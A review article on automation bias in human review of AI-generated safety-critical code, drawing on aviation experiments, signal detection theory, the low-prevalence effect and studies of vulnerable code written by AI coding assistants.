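# Automation bias in human review of AI-generated safety-critical code

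## Code review, AI-written code and automation bias

In code review, a programmer checks someone else's proposed change to a program for faults, and asks for corrections if needed, before approving or rejecting it. AI models now write a growing share of the code under review, and human review is the usual safeguard against their mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, could weaken that safeguard. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. If it affects code reviewers as it affects pilots, a reviewer's approval of AI-written code is less reliable than it appears.

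The concern is greatest for safety-critical software, whose failure can cause death, injury or major damage, as in aircraft, cars and medical devices. Tests cover only a small part of the situations such software will meet, so a reviewer who reasons about the code may be the only person to consider a rare combination of conditions that could hurt someone. Assurance also relies on human checking, partly through independence, where someone other than the producer of an item verifies it, and partly because few AI models could pass tool qualification, the formal process of showing that a development tool can be trusted for a stated use.

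### From prompt to merged code

A programmer can use an AI assistant, which suggests code as the programmer works, or a coding agent, which carries out a whole task and submits the change. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, a programmer describes a task and the company's Copilot agent works on it in the background. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that the agent pushes its changes there and requests a review. The programmer can mention the agent in a comment to have it do more work, or edit the code by hand. Automated tests often run on pull requests, but by default GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person clicks to allow the workflows.

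Two people may check AI-written code before it is merged. The first is the developer who prompted the AI, who knows the task, may have watched the agent work, and usually wants the task finished. The second is an independent reviewer, who sees the changed lines, the test results and a description that the agent may have written. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the change does not count and another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

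The separation is less clear in practice than in the rule. Each of the two can assume that the other read the code carefully, and reviewers seem to feel this uncertainty. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of them when the author was an AI, compared with 14.6% when the author was a person.

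The second check need not be human. In September 2026 GitHub began to let its Copilot reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for pull requests in which an AI agent contributes the code and an AI agent reviews it, whether or not a person also does. This is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Of those with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 7,625 (59%), people alone 1,316 (10%), and both 4,034 (31%). Maintainers sometimes read a change without leaving a record, so the human share is probably somewhat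 higher.

### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it is usually right. A reviewer who has approved thirty sound changes from one agent and no longer opens the test files has become complacent, even if the next change is also sound. Automation bias appears in the decision, when a reviewer relies on the system's output instead of checking the work. For example, a reviewer might approve a change because the agent's summary describes it as complete, without comparing the code with the requirement.

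An omission error happens when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose an AI review tool comments on the variable names in an infusion pump's software but not on a missing check for an empty syringe. A reviewer who fixes the names and approves the code has made an omission error.

A commission error occurs when a person acts on an automated system's wrong output. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent links a minor user interface change to an unrelated issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), and the programmer approves the link without checking it. Later stages rely on this link, so the summary describes the wrong problem and the system assigns reviewers with the wrong expertise.

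Reviewers can make both errors with the code itself. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) gives accepting a duplicated routine as an example of commission and overlooking a missing error handler or test as an example of omission. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, since a missing line does not appear on the screen.

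Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the term applies only when the person had access to evidence against the system's output, so not every wrong approval qualifies. They distinguish a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting that evidence, from a strong form, in which people know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. In code review, the weak form would be approving a change without trying an obvious input that would have made it fail. The strong form would be trying that input, getting an odd result, and approving the change anyway on the assumption that the agent had a reason for it.

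### The flight-simulation experiments

Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early demonstration of automation bias, a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

People also miss events without automation, so the next step was to compare responses to the same events with and without an aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, did this with a simulated flight task, and Skitka's final report on the project to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges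 and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

Each student met 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six. Students without the aid had no instructions to obey, so the 65% is a base rate rather than a measured effect of automation.

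The aid also improved overall performance. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, aided students responded correctly 83.03 times on average, compared with 71.85 for unaided students. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.67 and 83.68. The effect is therefore easy to overlook in ordinary use, because the average improves while the remaining errors are concentrated where the aid fails. In safety-critical work, a few such errors can outweigh many small gains.

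The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they estimated about 81% and 82%. Overestimating the aid therefore does not explain the result, at least not in any simple way. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These correlations fit an explanation based on handing over responsibility better than one based on admiration for the aid.

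A second experiment in the NASA report tested whether adding a second person reduces errors. Skitka compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring. The pairs missed as many unannounced events (omission errors) and followed as many wrong instructions (commission errors) as the students who worked alone. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed as many unannounced events. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and they watched the same screen as their partners at the same time. Each pair resembles two developers working with one agent more than a developer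 and a reviewer who reads the finished change later, so the experiment does not show whether a later review is more effective.

These percentages do not carry over to the review of, say, a brake controller. The students had ten minutes of practice, took part for course credit, and had to respond to a gauge within ten seconds. A professional reviewer has training, a reputation to lose and usually no such time limit. But the students could check the aid with one glance at a gauge that never erred. A code reviewer has no such gauge and has to work out from the requirements what the code should do, which takes far more effort. Experience does not guarantee fewer errors either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made omission errors more readily than inexperienced ones.

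### Attention as the common cause

Researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and proposed a single model based on attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People attend to the tasks that seem to need it, and a system that is usually right rarely seems to. Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision relies on the system's output instead of looking for other information. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it.

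Their review also identified conditions that worsen the bias, two of which fit coding agents closely. The bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis, and when users aren't told how confident to be in each case. A coding agent delivers a finished change, and it often presents doubtful changes as confidently as sound ones.

The model explains lapses partly by divided attention, which fits code review less well because reviewers often do nothing else while they review. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading electrocardiograms, and related it to how hard the system's output is to verify. People check less when checking is laborious. On that account, automation bias is likely to be a problem in code review, because checking a change properly can take as long as writing it.

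### What recent experiments add

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies concern healthcare, and most of the others concern defence, finance, public administration or hiring. None concerns code review, partly because the review excluded conference papers, and software engineers publish much of their research at conferences. Its findings are still a fair guide to what to expect of code reviewers.

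Trust in the system and task complexity came out as the main factors in automation bias. In a study of dermatologists, trust explained up to 24.1% of the variation in how far people relied on the AI. Senior reviewers are a better safeguard than junior ones, but they are still not dependable when the AI is wrong. In an experiment with 27 radiologists who read mammograms, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

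In a hiring experiment with 93 participants, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and people who were warned about possible AI errors checked more. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked. Many approval procedures rely on that kind of responsibility by requiring a named person to sign.

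Three of the studies, on decisions about teachers' contracts, police officers and mental health diagnoses, found no general deference to the AI. Participants followed advice that agreed with what they already thought and discounted the rest. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies miss people who express reluctance but rely on the advice anyway, as radiologists did in another experiment. The disagreement matters for code review because, if the three studies are right, a reviewer who expects AI code to be bad might reject too much of it rather than accept too much.

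### Why a reviewer might pass bad code

Reviewers may approve faulty AI-written changes because they trust the AI too much, but the evidence from people's own accounts is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, however, 64.9% of practitioners reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. What people report in a questionnaire may differ from what they do late in a working day. The students in the flight simulator, for example, underrated the aid but still obeyed it.

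Faults in AI-written code may also be hard to see. Spinellis argues that human programmers err in varied ways, through slips, overload or a misread specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing. A language model produces the most probable continuation, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code, and even an alert reviewer who is suspicious of AI could miss the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers Python tasks to complete with a coding agent that produced correct code, a defect that passed the available checks, or a defect that made the checks fail. The programmers readily noticed the defects that failed the checks, but often missed those that passed, and were often highly confident when they did. Automation bias or hard-to-see faults could explain this result, since all the code came from an agent and nobody reviewed the same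 defects under a human author's name. The participants were also prompting the agent themselves, and independent reviewers might have done better or worse.

The remaining explanation is lack of time. An agent can produce changes faster than people can read them, and a reviewer with a long queue may skim every change, whoever wrote it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) links high volumes of AI-generated code to shallower review, and shallower review to weaker reviewing skill later on. These links are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, and fatigue also makes them harder to interpret. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias, because the operator had no real chance to check.

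Several of these causes can contribute to a single approval, and the review record doesn't show which ones did. Experiments can separate them. If reviewers judge identical code differently when it is labelled as AI-written, trust is involved. If they miss a larger share of faults in AI code than in human code when neither is labelled, the code itself is harder to review. If they catch fewer faults as the queue grows, with the code and labels unchanged, the cause is lack of time. The distinction matters because warning reviewers against undue trust will do little for those who cannot see the fault or have only four minutes to look for it. The following sections try to distinguish the three explanations.

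## How many faults human reviewers find, and why rare ones escape

Reviewers missed faults long before AI models wrote code, so missing half the faults in an agent's changes suggests automation bias only if they would have missed fewer in a colleague's. The comparison starts from the detection rate for code of any origin, meaning the share of the faults present that a reviewer finds. Published rates range from about a fifth to about four fifths. The kind of fault and the reviewers' effort explain much of that spread, and differences in how researchers count explain some of the rest.

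### Formal inspections

The best-known high figure comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure much more elaborate than a modern pull request review. The team had about four members: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studied the material alone. At the inspection meeting one member, usually the programmer, paraphrased the work, covering all the logic and every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. The moderator recorded each error but kept the team from working out solutions, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. The programmer then corrected the errors, and the moderator checked that each was resolved. Meetings lasted two hours at most, since most teams found fewer errors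 after that.

Fagan's figure of 82% comes from one COBOL program of 4,439 statements, which two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna in 1975. Three to five people inspected the design and then the code. They found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' own testing found another 8. No more turned up in acceptance testing or the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 38 of the 46 errors found per thousand statements.

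The denominator leaves out any error still undiscovered after six months, so the true share can only be lower. Six months may be long enough to expose most errors in an insurer's data processing, but a medical device that fails only under a rare combination of conditions could run for years before failing. The inspections also covered the design, so the team caught some errors before anyone had written code, which a reviewer of pull requests cannot do. More encouragingly, about half of the errors that the inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were missing logic rather than wrong logic. People can evidently find omissions when a procedure takes them through everything the program should do.

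Ordinary review has kept little of Fagan's rigid process. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes the change as dramatic, and cites an earlier study in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. A safety-critical project that still holds formal inspections is closer to Fagan's conditions, so the 82% figure is relevant to it, though optimistic. Fagan estimated that a team of four would need 90 to 100 person-hours to take roughly a thousand lines of systems code through one inspection, from overview to follow-up, while a coding agent can write that much code in minutes.

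Records of everyday reviews do not give a comparable rate. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in the approved changes. That figure counts reviews rather than faults, so a review that found four bugs and missed a fifth would presumably count as a failure. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, with 516 reviews that identified a security defect and 374 that missed one. The 58% that identified the defect is not a reliable detection rate, because the researchers assembled the two groups in order to compare them. In that comparison, longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, and reviews of changes spread over many directories were less likely to.

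### Experiments with planted flaws

Experimenters avoid the counting problem by planting the flaws themselves, and most of this work concerns security. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues asked developers to find vulnerable code that the researchers had injected into Anchor CMS, a web application, according to a research paper that HackerNoon republished. The flaws included SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input straight into a database query, so an attacker can add commands to it. Later researchers describe the reviews as relatively ineffective, even though the developers knew they were looking for security flaws.

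That summary comes from *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), whose own experiment shows how much detection depends on the kind of flaw. The researchers recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Without mentioning security, they asked them to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. For 80 participants, the change contained an SQL injection vulnerability. For the other 66, it accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and the same kind of check would fix either.

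Of the 80 reviewers whose code contained an SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) whose code lacked a range check noticed the omission. SQL injection appears in textbooks and popular culture, and several reviewers who found it called it common or easy to notice. A missing range check has no such familiar pattern, and a reviewer has to imagine what would happen if someone entered −5. Every version also contained a functional bug, a mishandled corner case, which 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found.

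Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, and several said they had not been thinking about security the first time. Of the 52 who had missed the range check, only 7 found it, so 45 of the 66 reviewers with that flaw (68%) missed it both times. Eight people thought the corner-case bug was the vulnerability, but in the researchers' statistical model, finding that bug did not make a reviewer significantly less likely to find the flaw on the first attempt. Reviewers were more likely to find the flaw if they had reviewed code often in the past year or usually considered vulnerabilities while coding. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

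For safety-critical work, the range check is the more worrying of the two, because a dose, speed or pressure outside its safe range is the same type of fault. The 21% does not apply directly to such work. The participants were volunteers whose reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, and nothing depended on their answers. A reviewer of infusion pump software normally has a written requirement stating the permitted range, and perhaps a checklist. But those aids help only with hazards that someone has already identified and written down.

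A defect's position also affects whether reviewers find it. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change containing two defects, whose order the researchers varied. Participants were more likely to find whichever defect came first, though the effect was significant only for a mishandled corner case and not for a missing "break" statement. They tended to believe that position had made no difference. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) attributes such effects to attention fading over a long and demanding review.

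### What reviewers comment on

In ordinary projects, most review comments are about something other than whether the code works. *Does Order Matter?* cites a study in which 75% of the defects found in code review concerned maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code. At Microsoft, only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. Braz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source browser project, concerned potential security flaws. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings that most changes programmers make after review affect structure and documentation.

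These shares are not detection rates, because automated tests remove many functional faults before a reviewer sees the change, and there may be few left to comment on. Reviewers also have legitimate aims besides finding faults, such as spreading knowledge of the code through a team. Still, a long list of comments on a brake controller's software gives a safety assessor only weak evidence that anyone checked its behaviour, because most of the comments will be about names and layout.

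### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

The detection rate has a further weakness. A reviewer who objects to every change catches every fault and is of no use to anyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, deals with this by using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026), a proposal for measuring how well programming students check AI output, applies the theory to code and defines sensitivity as

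d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

The function Z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.8) is 0.84. In the usual version of the theory, each change seems faulty to the reviewer to some degree, faulty changes seem more so on average, and the impressions from sound and faulty changes form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves. If d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell faulty code from sound code.

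The decision criterion, c, describes how strong the impression must be before the reviewer objects:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before objecting and so leans toward approval. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a criterion (c) of 0. A year later the same reviewer flags 50% of faulty changes and 4.6% of sound ones. The reviewer can still tell good code from bad as well as before, with a sensitivity of 1.68, but has become more reluctant to object, which raises the criterion to 0.84.

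The distinction between sensitivity and criterion helps separate the possible reasons for passing bad code. Too much trust in an AI raises the criterion, while faults that look like correct code lower sensitivity. So does lack of time, because a reviewer who skims gathers less evidence. A tired reviewer may also raise the criterion to avoid an argument. The hit rates that Braz and colleagues report for the planted flaws are not enough to calculate d′, but their warning is a rough test of whether sensitivity or criterion was the problem. Once told that the code certainly contained a flaw, reviewers had every reason to lower their criterion. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection then found it, but the warning did little for the range check, which suggests that most of the reviewers who had missed that flaw lacked the sensitivity to find it.

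Low sensitivity seems to be a large part of the problem with AI-written code too. Dissanayake and colleagues watched programmers miss silent defects in an agent's work. The programmers either did generic checks that could not have exposed the defect or misread evidence in front of them.

### The prevalence effect

Reviewers' criteria may also depend on how often they meet a fault. The evidence comes from experiments on visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

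Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but they questioned what this meant. Their student participants searched displays of up to 18 objects for a tool. Ten who could not correct their answers missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when a fiftieth did. Another ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, a rise that was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses were slips, in which people had seen the tool but pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They doubted that the effect would trouble radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the students answered in under three seconds on average. But a real rise from 4% to 10% could easily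 have failed to reach significance with only ten people in a group.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening queue of an urban hospital over nine months. With these included, about 1% of the cases in the queue showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, where 50% of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. This difference was not significant, but it fits a shift in the readers' criterion for calling a case abnormal.

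This study is the closest analogue to code review in the literature, because experts worked at their own pace on cases with serious consequences. The comparison between its two conditions is imperfect, because they differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, and so cannot explain the lower miss rate.

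The mechanism looks fairly well established. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 40–60% of trials and one with targets in 1–30%. Searchers were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The standardised difference in their criterion for reporting one was 1.80, which is very large by the conventions of psychology. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals were as susceptible as novices. The effect size is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, and because fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

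People also seem to search for less time when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and another for how long the person looks before giving up. Attention may also lapse. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets primarily because their minds wander.

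How often each kind of target appears can affect detection, as can how often targets appear overall. In a mobile game that simulates airport screening, players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these very rare items and 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If code reviewers behave like these players, a reviewer who regularly catches missing null checks could still be poor at catching a timing fault that turns up once in several years.

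### Does the effect extend to code?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the share of faulty changes and measures how many faults code reviewers miss. One reason is the time required. If one change in a hundred contains a fault and each review takes ten minutes, a participant needs almost 17 hours on average to see one fault, whereas researchers can collect a thousand visual-search trials in an afternoon.

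There is reason to expect the low-prevalence effect in code review because it appears in many other tasks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards as susceptible to it. A reviewer who has approved ninety sound changes from an agent is in a similar position when reviewing the next one.

The effect could be weaker in code review because reviewers seldom learn promptly that they missed something. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there taught them how rare the targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people have even shifted the other way as targets became rare, widening their idea of what counted as one. A reviewer who rarely sees a real fault might then start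 objecting to harmless choices of style. On the other hand, automated tests that pass on nearly every change could affect reviewers in much the same way as repeated confirmation that nothing was there. It is an open question which influence is stronger in code review.

Reviewers can also look directly at a faulty line of code without noticing the fault, whereas a tool in a luggage image is visible to anyone who looks at the right spot. When sensitivity is as low as it was for the range check, a shift in the criterion can explain only some of the misses.

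Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the effect both in individuals who labelled images and in groups that decided labels by majority vote. If each person answers correctly with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which exceeds p only when p is above one half. If each person spots 40% of the rare targets, the majority spots about 35%. Code review usually lets a single reviewer block a change, which works better for rare faults. Three reviewers who each catch 40% would together catch about 78% if their misses were unrelated. But people who have all grown used to sound changes from the same agent may well miss the same faults.

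### When the generator improves

AI models are getting better at writing code, so the share of faulty changes should fall. The number of faults that escape review is the number of changes, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faults that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 changes and 10% contain a fault. Reviewers catch 80% of the 1,000 faults, and 200 escape into the product. A better agent then submits 10,000 changes, of which 1% are faulty. The reviewers, who now rarely see a fault, catch only half of the 100, and 50 escape. The table adds two variations.

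| Changes | Share faulty | Share caught | Faults caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 50% | 250 | 250 |

The percentages are invented, but the difference between the first two rows could occur in practice. The product is safer with the better agent, but review contributes much less to its safety. For the same number of reviews, reviewers now catch 50 faults instead of 800, so each fault they catch takes 200 reviews instead of 12 or 13. The old detection rate also no longer applies. Applying the old 20% miss rate to the new faults would predict 20 escapes, when the true number is 50. That error might go unnoticed in ordinary software, but in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, it understates the remaining faults by a factor of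 2.5.

The better agent does not guarantee fewer escapes. In the third row, the fault rate only halves while the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, so more faults escape than before. This is less likely than the second row if reviewers resemble the searchers in the visual experiments. When targets became fifty times rarer, Wolfe's volunteers missed about four times the share of them, so they missed far fewer in total. In the last row, each change is as reliable as in the second, but the agent produces five times as many changes, and 250 faults escape. Higher volume can therefore undo an improvement in quality even if reviewers give each change the same attention as before.

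A rise in the criterion alone could produce the drop from 80% to 50%. With the false-alarm rates from the earlier example, reviewers would wrongly object to 1,800 of the 9,000 sound changes at first, and to about 460 of the 9,900 later. Developers would find reviewers less annoying, and an office that judged review by its number of needless objections would record an improvement.

Becoming more reluctant can even be rational. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to keep expected costs as low as possible should object when the evidence is more likely under a fault than under sound code by a factor of at least

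((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the share of changes that are faulty. When p falls from 10% to 1%, the first term rises from 9 to 99. If a miss costs no more than a needless objection, the reviewer should then demand overwhelming evidence. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the factor is 1, and the reviewer should object as soon as a fault is the better explanation of what is on the screen. Misses in brake or infusion pump software can cost far more than that, so a criterion that drifts upward because faults are rare drifts in the wrong direction.

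The detection rate could also fall because the faults change. A better model presumably stops making conspicuous mistakes first, leaving faults like the missing range check, which even a warned reviewer usually misses. Sensitivity would then fall even if the reviewers' attitude stayed the same. A detection rate measured on last year's agent would be too high for this year's, and testing reviewers by planting last year's mistakes in the queue would not reveal the difference.

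## What programmers accept from AI assistants in security experiments

The number of faults that get past the developer who prompted the AI depends on how often the AI's code is faulty and how often the developer notices. Most experiments on this concern security vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. Security and safety are different goals, but many faults threaten both. Code that writes past the end of a block of memory can give an attacker control of a program, and it can also crash an infusion pump without an attacker.

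### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested a preview version of GitHub Copilot that suggested a continuation as the programmer typed. They wrote 89 short unfinished programs, each set up so that the next step could easily introduce a known type of weakness, and collected up to 25 continuations for each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, and later studies usually start from this figure. In the largest group of scenarios, which covered 18 of the 25 entries on a widely used list of dangerous weaknesses, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. The C figure is more relevant here because engineers write so much control software in C.

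Copilot tended to repeat common bad coding habits. In one scenario, its top suggestion stored a number as text in a space of 32 characters, although such a number can need 48. In others, it used memory without checking that the system had supplied any. The 40% vulnerability rate is a limited measure because Pearce and colleagues tested only scenarios where a weakness was likely, checked each program for only one type of weakness, and didn't check whether the programs worked. The version of Copilot they tested is also long obsolete.

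The best figures for current models come from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that had contained each one, and had coding agents write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agent wrote a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 performed best, producing code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks, compared with 16.4% to 24.7% for the others. At most about a third of any agent's working solutions were secure, so a developer who accepted the code after seeing that it worked would have accepted a vulnerability most of the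 time.

These rates do not describe ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a serious mistake and favoured large projects and complicated repairs. Vulnerabilities were less common on BaxBench, a benchmark that asks for the server side of a web application. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 17 of 26 working applications (65%) resisted every attack when the prompt did not mention security, and two further runs with a coding agent reached 70% and 75%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), Blain and Noiseux report vulnerabilities in 55.8% of 3,500 outputs, but they relied on their own company's analysis tool and on older or cheaper models such as GPT-4o. The share of working programs that are vulnerable therefore ranges from about a quarter to more than two thirds, depending mainly on the tasks.

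Two findings about current agents bear on safety-critical work. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never handled a weakness that depended on a policy the description left out. A hazard that nobody has turned into a written requirement poses the same problem. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested the effect of existing code by giving agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure for one of them. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the nearby code was less secure. On 96 web tasks, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours.

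Engineers who maintain a brake controller extend existing C code, so the larger of these effects applies to them. That effect also makes flaws harder for the developer to catch, because a copied flaw looks just like the code around it, and checking the new code against the project's conventions won't reveal it.

### Five short tasks

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran the best-known experiment on how people use AI-generated code. They randomly gave 33 of 47 participants access to an AI assistant, and the other 14 had none. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, in a separate panel from which participants could copy code. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were related to security.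 The researchers discarded one of the six tasks afterwards because its wording was too vague.

The table gives the share of each group whose answer was fully secure.

| Task | Language | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a given key | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only inside a permitted directory | Python | 12% | 29% |
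| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a whole number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

On the encryption task, people with the assistant were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. One participant received code that used a sound cipher but did not return the tag that lets a recipient detect tampering. The participant concluded that the tag was unnecessary and submitted the answer. On the signing task, the usual error was a poor source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant chose. Some of these libraries are described as insecure in their documentation. On the file task, the assistant's code typically checked that a path began with the name of the permitted directory, but such a path can still lead outside that directory.

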